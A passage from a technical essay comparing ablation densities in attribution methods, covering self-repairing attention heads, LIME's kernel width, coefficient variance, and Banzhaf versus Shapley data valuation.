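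All of this supports keeping most of the input visible, but it doesn't show that light masking is safe. In one example from Jain and colleagues, the ResNet misclassified a flatworm photograph whichever small portion they hid. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) suggests that scattered removal can change a classification more than orderly removal, because the pattern of the gaps adds information. Fitting a linear surrogate requires random masks, so a researcher can't avoid this problem by hiding neat blocks in a fixed order.

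Improving how patches were removed helped more than removing fewer of them. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of separate patches, called tokens, so Jain and colleagues could leave out the tokens for the hidden regions. The transformer then kept its original predictions with large parts of the image missing, and when a prediction did change, the new label was usually still related to the picture. Retraining the ResNet on images with half of the patches blacked out also reduced the bias. But the retrained ResNet has different weights, so an explanation of its predictions may not explain the original's, which is a problem for someone who wants to understand the original network.

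### Units with backups

The main objection to light ablation is that it makes a unit with a backup look unimportant. The substitutes formula implies this, and language models contain many such units.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so might be expected to produce backups. Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to single attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between words, and to ordinary text instead of one chosen task. The amount of repair varied widely from head to head.

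*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for a well-studied task in which GPT-2 small must complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. Three heads known as name movers promote "Mary". In the intact model, the margin for the right name over the wrong one averages 2.57. Removing all three heads lowers it only to 2.29, because eight other heads increase their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held these eight backups at their intact-model outputs, so that they could not respond, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

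Part of any such repair might be an artefact of normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals and so amplifies whatever is left after a removal. Gong and colleagues checked this by holding the scale factors at their values in the intact network. About 80% of the growth in the backups' effects remained, so rescaling was not the main cause.

Measurements on the intact model barely detect the backups. Gong and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head, where a random ranking would give 50%. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone gave 60%, and the best of the other intact-model methods gave 67%. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the name movers were removed gave 94%. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect as a unit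 that does nothing, so no score built only from those measurements could tell the two apart.

Light random masks remove several units at once, so they can reveal backups, but they rarely remove the right combination. Suppose each head had a 2.5% chance of removal, the fraction Shah and colleagues used for the much smaller units in their GPT-2 experiment. All three name movers would be missing in about one mask in 64,000, or roughly three of the 200,000 masks Shah and colleagues ran. With half the heads removed, all three would be missing in one mask in eight. The backups respond somewhat when only one or two name movers are missing, so a light fit would pick up part of their effect, but probably not much.

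A similar problem arises with training data. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a typical photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If the masks keep nearly all of the training set, every subset contains many similar photographs, so the output hardly varies. The similar photographs then each get almost no weight, even if together they have a large effect on the prediction.

### Whether the low scores are wrong

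A defender of light ablation can accept all of these findings. If removing one backup head from the intact model changes almost nothing, then a score near zero correctly describes the effect of losing that head alone. This is compatible with the distinction Gong and colleagues draw between intact-model scores, which show which components already matter, and their own scores, which show which ones start to matter after a specific loss.

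This reply seems right for single removals, but it doesn't cover everything people want from importance scores. The name movers do promote the right name in the intact model, so a reader who concluded from the small effect of removing them that they play no part would misunderstand how the model works. The reply also applies only to removing one unit, while even COAR's light masks remove hundreds or thousands. For the ImageNet ResNet-50 at a density of 0.95, the difference between a filter's coefficient and its single-removal effect is roughly 0.05 times the sum of its interactions with the other 22,719 filters, and that sum could be large even if each interaction is weak.

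Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether ablation creates a different system. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two "core" neurons in each model that accounted for just over half of the verdict. They changed the signal from these neurons in steps rather than deleting it, going from its normal value through a neutral midpoint to the value it would have for the opposite answer. At each step, they measured how much other units later in the model contributed to the verdict.

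Those contributions changed in nearly straight lines. Of the 81 units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these sloped in the direction that compensates for a weaker core signal. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the contributions at two held-out intermediate settings, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that a compensating unit already opposes the core signal in the intact model, and that ablation releases this opposition rather than causing the unit to switch on.

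The slope, which they write γ, plays the same role as the pair interaction I in the previous section. Let a be a unit's contribution when the core signal is neutral, so its contribution in the intact model is a + γ. If masks neutralise the core signal with probability 1 − p and nothing else interacts with the unit, its coefficient is a + γp. For a compensating unit γ is negative, so its score is lowest near the intact system and can be negative there. In Qwen2.5-7B, one such neuron contributed −5.7 to the verdict margin in the intact model and +8.7 after Ahmad and colleagues pushed the core signal far enough in the other direction. Judged by its score in the intact model, this neuron would appear to hinder the verdict, although it supports the verdict once the core signal is reversed.

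Ahmad and colleagues claim the straight-line relation only for values between the core neurons' normal signal and its full reversal. Beyond that range, the response levelled off. Their evidence also comes mainly from one task, with a check on GPT-2 small in which seven of ten heads followed the same rule. If the relation held everywhere, a heavily ablated model would be the same system at a different setting, and there would be much less reason to worry about broken networks, but these results do not show that it does.

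Their results show a weakness in using the fraction removed to measure how intact a system is. Setting a core neuron to zero, or to its average over many prompts, shifted its signal by a different amount for each prompt, and for some prompts moved it well outside the neuron's normal range. So even a mask that removes only one unit can push a model into a state it would never reach on its own.

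## How LIME's kernel width changes the effective density

LIME's regression gives less weight to samples with more of the input hidden, and the kernel width controls how fast this weight falls. This seems to let LIME avoid choosing between light and heavy ablation. A narrower kernel should move the fit towards the intact input, which means a higher effective density. The size of this shift depends on which samples LIME drew.

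### The sampling rule and the weight

With unlimited samples, a weighted regression gives the same coefficients as an unweighted one whose masks are sampled in proportion to their original frequency times their weight. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) prove this equivalence in *GLIME*. The effective density is the mean share of units kept in masks sampled this way, so it depends on both the sampling rule and the kernel.

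For text and images, a sample with a share t of its units hidden has the weight

exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2v²)),

where v is the kernel width. The term 1 − √(1 − t) is the cosine distance between the mask and the all-ones mask of the intact input. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, derive this form and give the default width as v = 0.25. The code for text says 25 because it multiplies the distances by 100. At the default, the weight is 1 for the intact input, 0.50 with half of the units hidden and 0.14 with three quarters hidden.

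The sampling rules differ between data types:

- For images, LIME divides the picture into segments and hides each one independently with probability one half.
- For text, it draws the number of distinct words to delete uniformly, from one word to all of them, and then picks that many at random.
- For tables, it redraws the value of every feature and records whether the new value falls in the same range as the old one.

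Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) describe the image rule in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* and give the same default width of 0.25. Their formula omits the factor of 2, but this omission makes little difference to what follows.

### An image with 50 segments

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) ran LIME with 50 segments and 1,000 samples, which it calls the default settings. Before weighting, the number of hidden segments has a mean of 25, a variance of 12.5 and a standard deviation of about 3.5. Near 25, the logarithm of the default weight falls by about 0.066 for each additional hidden segment. Under a normal approximation, the kernel lowers the mean by the variance times this slope, or about 0.8. The weighted mean is therefore about 24.2 hidden segments, for an effective density of 0.52. Without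 the factor of 2, the mean would be about 23.5.

The shift is about 0.8 segments regardless of how many segments the image has, because the variance is proportional to the number of segments and the slope is inversely proportional to it. With 200 segments, the effective density is 0.504.

The kernel has so little effect because there are almost no lightly masked images to give more weight to. Only about two masks in a billion hide five or fewer of the 50 segments. Rashid and colleagues point out that the familiar drawing of LIME, with samples clustered around the input, is accurate only when there are very few segments. With more segments, nearly all the samples lie at a similar distance from the input. The default kernel therefore offers almost no protection against the distorted predictions that Jain and colleagues found for half-hidden photographs.

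Even a very large change in the kernel width can go unnoticed. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around LIME, uses a default kernel width of 25 for images, a hundred times LIME's own default. If the wrapper passes this value to LIME unchanged, every sample gets practically the same weight, and the effective density is 0.50, compared with 0.52 at LIME's default.

The width has to be about 0.04 to bring the mean down to 12 or 13 hidden segments. An exact sum over all possible counts gives a mean of 13.0 at that width. But only about five random masks in 10,000 hide 13 or fewer segments. The effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is about four per 10,000 samples. The usual 1,000 samples therefore contain less information than one full-weight sample.

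### Why the same kernel does more for text

Text LIME draws every number of deletions equally often, so it produces many lightly edited samples, which the kernel gives more weight to. The table uses the formula above to compare a 50-segment image with a text of 50 distinct words. The effective sample is the effective sample size as a share of the samples drawn. It excludes the intact input, which LIME adds as an extra sample.

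| Width v | Image: mean hidden | Image: density | Image: effective sample | Text: mean deleted | Text: density | Text: effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No kernel | 25 | 0.50 | 100% | 25.5 | 0.49 | 100% |
| 0.25 (default) | 24.2 | 0.52 | 95% | 15.1 | 0.70 | 65% |
| 0.20 | 23.8 | 0.52 | 90% | 12.9 | 0.74 | 56% |
| 0.04 | 13.0 | 0.74 | 0.04% | 3.4 | 0.93 | 13% |

At the default kernel width, LIME's effective density is about 0.52 for images and about 0.70 for text. Raising it to 0.74 removes less than half of the effective sample for text but nearly all of it for images.

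The figure for text is an average over a wide range. After reweighting, the number of deleted words has a standard deviation of about 10, compared with about 3.4 for the number of hidden segments. Words are also no longer kept or deleted independently, since a mask that keeps one word probably deletes few words overall and keeps the others too. The coefficient theorem therefore doesn't apply exactly, and Mardaoui and Garreau's formula for a word's coefficient includes a correction that involves all the other words.

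The masks that determine a text ranking have a slightly different average density, about 0.63. The ranking of two words depends on the difference between their coefficients, which is the average effect of swapping one word for the other. Only masks that keep exactly one of the two provide information about this effect, and such masks are rare when LIME deletes almost nothing or almost everything.

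### Tables and their disputed default

By default, LIME divides each numerical column of a table into four ranges with equal shares of the training data. For each sample and column, it picks one of the four at random, draws a value from it, and sets the mask entry to 1 only if that range contains the original value. Before any weighting, a numerical feature is therefore "kept" with probability 1/4. According to its documentation, LIME redraws categorical features in proportion to how common each value is in the training data. If 2% of the training rows share the input's value, that feature has a density of 0.02.

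The weight for tables uses Euclidean distance, so with m changed features it is exp(−m/(2v²)). This is a product of one factor per feature, which means the reweighted features are still independent and the coefficient theorem holds exactly. For numerical features the effective density is

p = 1 / (1 + 3 exp(−1/(2v²))).

The correct default for v with d columns is 0.75√d, as defined in the *lime tabular* source code, but published papers differ. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives this value, while *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives 0.75d, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives √(0.75d), and *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) gives 0.75.

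With ten columns, the correct default width is 2.4 and the effective density is 0.27. The two formulas from Garreau and von Luxburg give widths of 7.5 and 2.7, with densities of 0.25 and 0.26, so their mistakes barely change the density here. A width of 0.75 would raise the density to 0.45. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* objects that the default is too wide to count as local, because it exceeds 1 with two or more columns. The density of 0.27 supports this objection, since it means that nearly three quarters of the features in a typical reweighted sample have moved to a different range.

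### What the theory says about width

In *Explaining the Explainer*, the first theoretical analysis of LIME, Garreau and von Luxburg show that for a linear model, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own slopes. The constant of proportionality depends on the kernel width, and for some widths it is zero, so an important feature disappears from the explanation.

A LIME coefficient compares samples whose value lies in the input's range with samples whose value lies outside it. Changing the kernel width moves the centre of the weighted samples between the input and the average of the data. If the centre is exactly in the middle of the range, the values inside and outside have the same average, so the coefficient is zero however steep the model is.

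In this analysis the weights depended on the distance between the values, whereas LIME's own code only counts how many features have changed range. Garreau and von Luxburg analysed that version in their second paper and found that the coefficients of a linear model do not depend on the width, as the slope formula predicts for features that don't interact. A feature can still disappear because of the number of ranges. With five ranges instead of four, an input near the centre of evenly spread data falls in the middle range, and its coefficients come out close to zero.

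For models with interactions, the width also matters in the default version. Garreau and von Luxburg found a feature in a model of wine data whose LIME coefficient changed sign as the width grew. Mardaoui and Garreau found the same for text. In one document, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. In a long text, these widths correspond to densities of roughly 0.86 and 0.75. The default width of 0.25 is not far above where the sign changes. Mardaoui and Garreau say they know of no principled way to choose the width.

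Their convergence theorem doesn't help much with this choice. It guarantees stable coefficients only if the number of samples exceeds a bound that includes the factor exp(10/v²), which is more than 10⁶⁹ at the default width. Far fewer samples are probably enough in practice, because about two thirds of the text samples still count at that width.

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) found that image LIME's scores are close to integrated gradients summed over each segment. Integrated gradients average a model's sensitivity along a straight path from a blank image to the real one. This fits the density of 0.52, since both methods mostly measure how the model behaves well away from the intact image.

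### Very narrow kernels and all-zero explanations

A narrower kernel makes LIME more local, but one that is too narrow can fail to explain the intact input. Gaudel and colleagues varied the kernel width when explaining a random forest trained on wine data. At a width of 0.1, LIME returned a coefficient of zero for every feature, and between widths of 0.75 and 100 the ranking of the features changed. They attribute the zeros to nearly all the weight falling on the original input, which left the regression with almost nothing to compare it with.

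That can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying all the weights by a small constant doesn't change an ordinary least-squares fit. But LIME uses ridge regression, which penalizes the squared size of the coefficients. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) shows that this penalty dominates when the weights are small and pulls the coefficients towards zero. The paper argues that LIME doesn't need the penalty, since the samples are a model's exact outputs, without noise.

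For the 50-segment image, a width of 0.04 gives the average random mask a weight of about four millionths, so 1,000 masks have a combined weight of 0.004. The intact image alone has a weight of 1, and the default penalty also has a strength of 1, so the coefficients would be close to zero even if the segments mattered a great deal. At the default width, the masks have a combined weight of about 500, and the penalty has little effect.

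The penalty probably also explains why *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* claims that all coefficients tend to zero as the width does. This claim contradicts the paper's formula for linear models, in which the coefficients do not depend on the width. With no penalty and unlimited samples, the density tends to 1 as the width shrinks, and each coefficient tends to the single-removal effect. Garreau and von Luxburg used the default penalty in their experiments, which would produce the zeros they observed.

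Gaudel and colleagues propose an alternative, S-LIME, which draws samples close to the input and weights them equally. For an image, it blends each segment slightly with black instead of hiding it completely, and the width sets the maximum amount of blending. As the width shrinks, the coefficients approach the model's gradient at the intact image, which is how fast the output changes when a segment begins to fade. This gradient can differ greatly from the effect of removing the whole segment. A random forest's output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and Gaudel and colleagues acknowledge that S-LIME's scores for a forest are useless if the width is too small. They also note that the method can't work on text, because a word is either present or absent.

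### Choosing a width by fit and stability

Visani and colleagues treat the width as a trade-off between stability and fit. A wide kernel gives many samples substantial weight, so repeated runs of LIME produce similar coefficients. But one straight line then has to approximate a larger part of the model, so it fits worse. On a toy curve with one input variable, they found that stability rose steadily with the width while R² fell.

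OptiLIME lets the user set a target R² and searches for the largest kernel width that meets it, which should be the most stable of the widths that do. Visani and colleagues applied it with a target of 0.9 to a model of mortality risk based on 79 clinical features from 14,407 people. The best width differed between the two patients they show, so no single default would have been best for both.

The trade-off is convincing for smooth changes in numerical values, but it may not hold when LIME hides whole units. In the three-unit example with substitutes, R² was much higher at a density of 0.1 than at 0.9, so it doesn't rise steadily as samples get closer to the intact system. Gaudel and colleagues also found that R² could be poor at small widths and did not change steadily with the width, though the penalty may be partly responsible. More importantly, a user who reaches a target R² of 0.9 still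 doesn't know which removals the scores predict. In the three-unit example, a user looking for a good fit could choose a density of 0.1, where the scores are badly wrong about the removal of one substitute.

Recent work has not settled on a rule for choosing the kernel width. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, lists OptiLIME alongside a method that adapts the kernel while fitting the surrogate. *Green LIME* (2025) treats the choice as unresolved and notes that a sensible width is hard to pick without already knowing how the model behaves near the input. *Regional Explanations* (2026) computed LIME scores for a random forest on 1,000 German credit records with 20 features and found that a slight change in width could alter the coefficients considerably.

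*Beyond Linear Surrogates* changes the surrogate instead. Its method, HF-LIME, had a lower prediction error than LIME at all six widths tested, by 65% on average. A better fit at each width doesn't determine which width to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes locality as a modelling assumption about which altered inputs should represent nearby alternatives, which seems right.

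Some researchers still choose a small width simply because it sounds local. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used a width of 0.1 with 200 samples per prediction "to preserve locality". With a Gaussian kernel of that width, a sample at distance 1 from the input has a weight of at most e⁻⁵⁰. Unless the perturbations were very small, few of the 200 samples can have had much influence.

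### When to sample at the wanted density

A researcher who wants a particular density can draw masks at that density and weight them equally. Tan and colleagues recommend this in general, and prove that it converges much faster than reweighting when the regression includes a penalty. For the kernel exp(−m/v²), which is based on squared Euclidean distance with m units hidden, they show that LIME is equivalent to keeping each unit independently with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/v²)).

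Their diagnosis of the default image settings is less reliable. They calculate that at a width of 0.25, a sample with half of its 20 segments hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and they blame such tiny weights for LIME's instability. But with the cosine distance that Rashid and colleagues describe for image LIME, the weight is about 0.5, so the default image kernel downweights samples too little.

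A short calculation shows when reweighting is affordable. Suppose the masks keep each of n units with probability one half, and the researcher reweights them to behave like independent masks at density p. By the effective-sample measure, this requires

(1 + (2p − 1)²)ⁿ

times as many runs as sampling at p directly. For p = 0.75 the factor is about 9 with ten units, 87 with twenty and 70,000 with fifty. (The cosine kernel at v = 0.04 loses somewhat less, about 2,600-fold, because it produces a narrower range of hidden counts than independent masks would.) For p = 0.52 and fifty units the extra cost is only about 8%.

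Reweighting therefore makes sense when the shift is small, when there are only a few units, or when the original masks cover a wide range of densities, as they do for text. It also lets a researcher compare several densities using one batch of runs, which helps when each run takes a lot of compute. For an image with dozens of segments and a target density well above one half, direct sampling takes much less compute.

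Some LIME implementations already let users set the sampling density directly. The tidymodels documentation for LIME in R lists a removal probability for image segments, with a default of 0.5, and VisuaLIME has a similar setting. To fit at a density of 0.75, a user would set the removal probability to 0.25 and make the kernel wide enough to have no effect.

Sampling more evenly does not by itself change the density. Rashid and colleagues sample each possible number of hidden segments equally often, to avoid collecting hundreds of nearly identical outputs. They multiply each weight by a factor that restores the original frequencies, so with unlimited samples the scores converge to those of ordinary image LIME, and the density stays at about one half. A researcher who wants a different density would have to remove or replace that correction.

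## The case for removing half, on statistical grounds

To score a unit, a researcher compares masks that contain it with masks that lack it. At p = 0.5 the two groups are the same size. At p = 0.95 nineteen masks out of twenty contain the unit, so the score depends heavily on the few that don't. If every run is equally noisy, removing half therefore gives the most precise coefficients for a given number of runs.

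### The variance of a coefficient

Suppose a researcher fits the linear surrogate to m independent masks, with m much larger than the number of units. Let σ² be the residual variance, meaning the variance of the recorded outputs around the best linear surrogate. About pm masks contain unit i and (1 − p)m lack it. Once the regression has accounted for the other units, the coefficient is roughly the difference between two averages, one over each set of masks. The variance of an average is the variance of one output divided by the number of outputs, and the variances of two independent averages add up. The variance of the coefficient is therefore approximately

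σ²/(pm) + σ²/((1 − p)m) = σ² / (m p(1 − p)).

If σ² is the same at every density, this is smallest at p = 0.5, where p(1 − p) is 0.25. The same precision takes about 2.8 times as many masks at p = 0.9, where p(1 − p) is 0.09, and about 5.3 times as many at p = 0.95. The formula is symmetric in p and 1 − p, so removing a tenth of the units takes as many masks as removing nine tenths.

Subtracting the two averages directly, without a regression, does not remove the variation caused by all the other units, so σ² has to include it. But this method works even with far fewer masks than units.

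### Reusing trained networks

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used the direct subtraction to estimate how much more often a network labels an image correctly when a given training image is in its training set. For a dataset of 50,000 images, leaving out one image at a time would have taken millions of training runs, even if the estimates were allowed a standard deviation as large as 0.1. So they trained a pool of networks on random subsets and, for each training image, compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. Because every network contributes to every image's score, the number of runs needed no longer grows with the size of the dataset.

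Their bound on the expected squared error with t networks is 1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t), plus a term that is negligible for large t. The first two terms are the formula above with σ² set to 1.

According to Ilyas and colleagues, half-size subsets use each trained network most efficiently in this method, while larger subsets bring the estimate closer to the true effect of removing a single example. Feldman and Zhang compromised by keeping 70% of the data. They trained 4,000 networks each for CIFAR-100 (a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits), and 2,000 for ImageNet.

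By the variance formula, keeping 70% of the training data requires only 19% more networks than keeping half for the same precision. Keeping 95% would have required about 17,700 networks to match the precision of the 4,000 trained on 70% subsets. Training on 70% of the data also lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy only modestly, from about 76% to 72.3%.

The results were still somewhat noisy. Feldman and Zhang ran the CIFAR-100 procedure twice, with 2,000 networks each time, to find pairs in which a training image strongly influenced a test image. The two runs selected 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each list were also in the other.

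Feldman and Zhang add that with half-size subsets their score is closely related to the Shapley value, but the average they describe, over uniformly random subsets, is the Banzhaf value.

Ilyas and colleagues proved a version of the coefficient theorem for this estimator at p = 0.5. Their lemma assumes random subsets of exactly half the training set, an output of 1 if the network labels the target correctly and 0 otherwise, and least squares without a penalty. As the number of networks grows, the regression coefficients approach half the influence estimates, up to a factor that is close to 1 for large training sets. The half appears only because the lemma codes mask entries as −1 and 1, so adding an image changes its entry by two. With masks of zeros and ones, the coefficients would approach the influence estimates themselves, up to the same factor.

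Ilyas and colleagues found that influence estimates predicted outputs much worse than datamodels on every measure they tried. They attribute the gap to the regression method, the number of networks and the use of right-or-wrong outcomes instead of margins.

### When the runs are noisy

The residual variance σ² combines the variance from interactions, which the linear fit misses, with s², the variance between runs caused by randomness in training.

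Run-to-run noise remains even when almost nothing is removed, because two networks trained on the full dataset still give different outputs. Its contribution to a coefficient's variance is s²/(m p(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. If training time is proportional to the number of images kept, the computing time needed for a given precision is proportional to 1/(1 − p). By this measure, removing half is still too little, because the computing time keeps falling as p goes to 0.

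The table shows these effects relative to p = 0.5, calculated from the formulas. The last column applies to a system with no run-to-run noise and only pairwise interactions between units.

| Kept fraction p | Masks needed, constant noise | Training time needed, constant noise | Masks needed, no noise, pair interactions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.8 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.84 |
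| 0.90 | 2.8 | 5 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 5.3 | 10 | 0.19 |
| 0.975 | 10.3 | 20 | 0.10 |

For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 1.5 million networks at a density of p = 0.1, 750,000 at 0.2, 300,000 at 0.5 and 600,000 at 0.75. Each image is therefore kept in about 150,000 networks at the three lower densities and missing from about 150,000 at 0.75. Leaving each image out of that many networks at p = 0.95 would require training three million, which would take about three years on a single A100 processor if training time grows with the size of the subset.

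Noise probably makes up most of the residual in their setting, since at p = 0.5 the linear predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with outputs averaged over 100 networks per subset. But this correlation pools many target images, and some images have much higher margins than others whatever the subset, so it may overstate the fit for any one image.

### When the same mask always gives the same output

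Zeroing the same filters in a trained classifier gives the same output for a photograph every time, so s² is zero and only the missed interactions remain. If units interact only in pairs, the variance missed by the linear fit is (p(1 − p))² times Q, where Q is the sum of the squared interactions over all pairs. Dividing by m p(1 − p) gives an approximate coefficient variance of

p(1 − p) Q / m.

The number of masks needed falls as p approaches 1. At p = 0.95, a researcher would need about a fifth as many masks as at p = 0.5, whereas the constant-noise formula gives 5.3 times as many.

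The approximation treats the size of the surrogate's error as unrelated to whether unit i is in the mask, which is wrong for interactions that involve i itself. For large m, the exact variance is

[p(1 − p) Q′ + (1 − 3p(1 − p)) Qᵢ] / m,

where Qᵢ covers the pairs that include i and Q′ all the others. The factor in front of Qᵢ rises from 0.25 at p = 0.5 towards 1 at p = 1. In the three-unit example, going from p = 0.5 to p = 0.9 cuts the variance of A's coefficient from 0.25/m to 0.09/m but raises that of each B from 0.25/m to 0.73/m. In a network with thousands of filters, most pairs don't include any given filter, so the first term usually dominates and light removal is cheaper.

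Most systems fall somewhere between the two cases. With both noise and pair interactions, and many units, the variance is roughly

[s²/(p(1 − p)) + p(1 − p) Q] / m.

Removing half is then best if s² is at least as large as the variance the linear fit misses at p = 0.5, which is Q/16. With less noise, there are two best densities, one on each side of 0.5. If s² is a tenth of Q/16, the variance is lowest at p = 0.09 and p = 0.91. If s² is a hundredth of Q/16, it is lowest at p = 0.03 and p = 0.97.

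This may be one reason why datamodels keep between 10% and 75% of the training set while COAR keeps 90% or more of a model's components. That explanation is an inference from the formulas. Shah and colleagues chose light ablation for COAR to avoid damaging the model, and did not mention variance. Real networks also have interactions among larger groups, which can become stronger as p rises and cancel some of the benefit.

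### Rankings that withstand noise

Many users of attribution scores need only the ranking, for instance to throw out the worst training examples. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, looked for the score whose ranking is most robust to noise. They explain a trained model's performance, such as its accuracy on held-out data. They compared semivalues, which average a unit's marginal effects with weights that depend only on subset size. Single-removal effects, the Shapley value and bᵢ(p) at every density are all semivalues.

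They measure robustness by the safety margin, which concerns pairs of training examples where one is better than the other by at least τ on average at every subset size. The safety margin is the smallest change to the outputs of all 2ⁿ subsets that could reverse the order of such a pair. The size of a change is the square root of the summed squared changes to the individual outputs.

The margin is τ for single-removal effects and τ·2^(n/2 − 1) for the Banzhaf value, the largest of any semivalue. With ten training examples, it is τ for single removals, 5.8τ for the Shapley value and 16τ for the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value has the largest margin because it weights all subsets equally, so a worst-case disturbance can't concentrate on subsets that carry more weight than others.

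The Banzhaf margin grows exponentially with the number of examples, but so does the total noise. If each of the 2ⁿ outputs is off by e, the total noise is e·2^(n/2). The margin therefore corresponds to an error of τ/2 per output, however many examples there are.

Wang and Jia scored CIFAR-10 images five times with different random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for single-removal effects, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. Part of the gap may reflect how many networks contributed to each score, because a single-removal effect is the difference between two outputs and its noise can't average out unless the researcher repeats the training.

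A stable ranking isn't always the most useful one. Wang and Jia gave a tenth of the training examples wrong labels in 13 datasets and flagged the lowest-scoring tenth. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that were mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples that were flagged. Random flagging would score about 0.10. Flagging by single-removal effects scored between 0.07 and 0.17, so noise had removed most of the effects' value.

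The Banzhaf value did much better and came first on six of the 13 datasets. Averaging Wang and Jia's results gives 0.33 for the Banzhaf value and 0.35 for the Shapley value, although they call the Banzhaf value's overall performance the best. In their other test, they sampled high-scoring examples more often when training networks, and the Banzhaf value came first or tied for first on 11 of the 13 datasets.

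The safety margin also assumes that one example beats the other by at least τ at every subset size. Groups of substitutes or complements break this assumption, because their members matter much more at some subset sizes than at others.

Wang and Jia estimate the Banzhaf value with the same subtraction of averages that Feldman and Zhang used, with independent masks at p = 0.5. The number of runs needed to bring every score within ε of its true value grows only with 1/ε² and the logarithm of n. Sampling separately for each example takes n times as many runs. Wang and Jia present such an estimator as unique to the Banzhaf value among existing semivalue-based scores. But the coefficient theorem gives the same subtraction at every density strictly between 0 and 1, so being able to reuse runs is no reason to choose exactly half.

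Li and Yu reply in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* that the most robust density depends on the noise. For example, if networks trained on less data are noisier, with s² proportional to 1/p, the variance is proportional to 1/(p²(1 − p)), which is smallest at p = 2/3. If training time is also proportional to p, a fixed amount of computing time is enough for more networks at smaller p. This cancels the effect of the extra noise, and half is again the best choice.

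Wang and Jia chose not to model the noise. They argue that it is hard to analyse even for a linear regression with one variable, and that faulty hardware or an attacker could disturb the outputs unpredictably. They also list the worst-case guarantee as a limitation. A worst case seems too pessimistic for ordinary training noise, since a researcher can estimate s² by training several networks on the same subset and repeating this at a few densities.

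### Fewer masks than units

The fraction removed matters differently when a researcher can use only a few dozen masks. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores the sentences of a document by their effect on a language model's answer. For each mask, it deletes each sentence with probability one half and records the log-odds that the model would give its original answer. It then fits a linear surrogate to these log-odds with an L1 penalty. In the paper's main example, 32 masks are enough to score 98 sentences.

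Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose to delete each sentence independently with probability one half because this makes the regression "well-behaved". By a standard result for sparse regression, the number of masks needed then grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. They found that few sentences usually matter, counting a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the probability of the statement they were explaining by at least a factor of two. When they scored single words instead, the surrogate predicted the effects of deletions less well. They suggest this is because more words matter to each statement, or because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

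The probability of a fixed answer given a fixed text has no run-to-run noise, so the variance argument alone might favour light removal here. But with 32 masks at p = 0.95, about 19 of the 98 sentences would never be deleted, so the masks would provide no evidence about their effects. About 32 more would be deleted only once. At p = 0.5, the chance that a given sentence is never deleted is about one in four billion.

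Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe their method as roughly LIME with equal weights, and call the surrogate global because it approximates the model under arbitrary deletions. In practice, it approximates the model when about half of the document's sentences are missing, because a uniform draw from all subsets of 98 sentences almost always keeps between 34 and 64.

Deleting half of the sentences can change the meaning of the rest. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a text says that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York, and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. Half of the masks remove that sentence at p = 0.5, compared with one in twenty at p = 0.95.

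They also expect the linear surrogate to fail when many sentences contain the same information, and recommend checking it on a few held-out masks.

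## The case for averaging over all densities

A researcher who fits a surrogate at p = 0.5 could have chosen 0.4 or 0.7 and got different scores. If any single density is arbitrary, one alternative is to compute each unit's average marginal effect at every density from 0 to 1 and score the unit by the mean. The result is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members.

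Averaging is also useful in practice because researchers rarely know in advance at which density a unit's effect will show up. Lin and colleagues stamped a small red square on 50 CIFAR-10 training images, so that the classifier learned to mislabel any photograph with the square. Removing up to half of the training set at random did not change the wrong prediction. The poisoned images only made a difference when between 10% and 50% of the data remained, so a researcher who used only p = 0.9 would have found almost no effect.

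### The integral and the total

In the notation used so far, the Shapley value of unit i is

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ bᵢ(p) dp.

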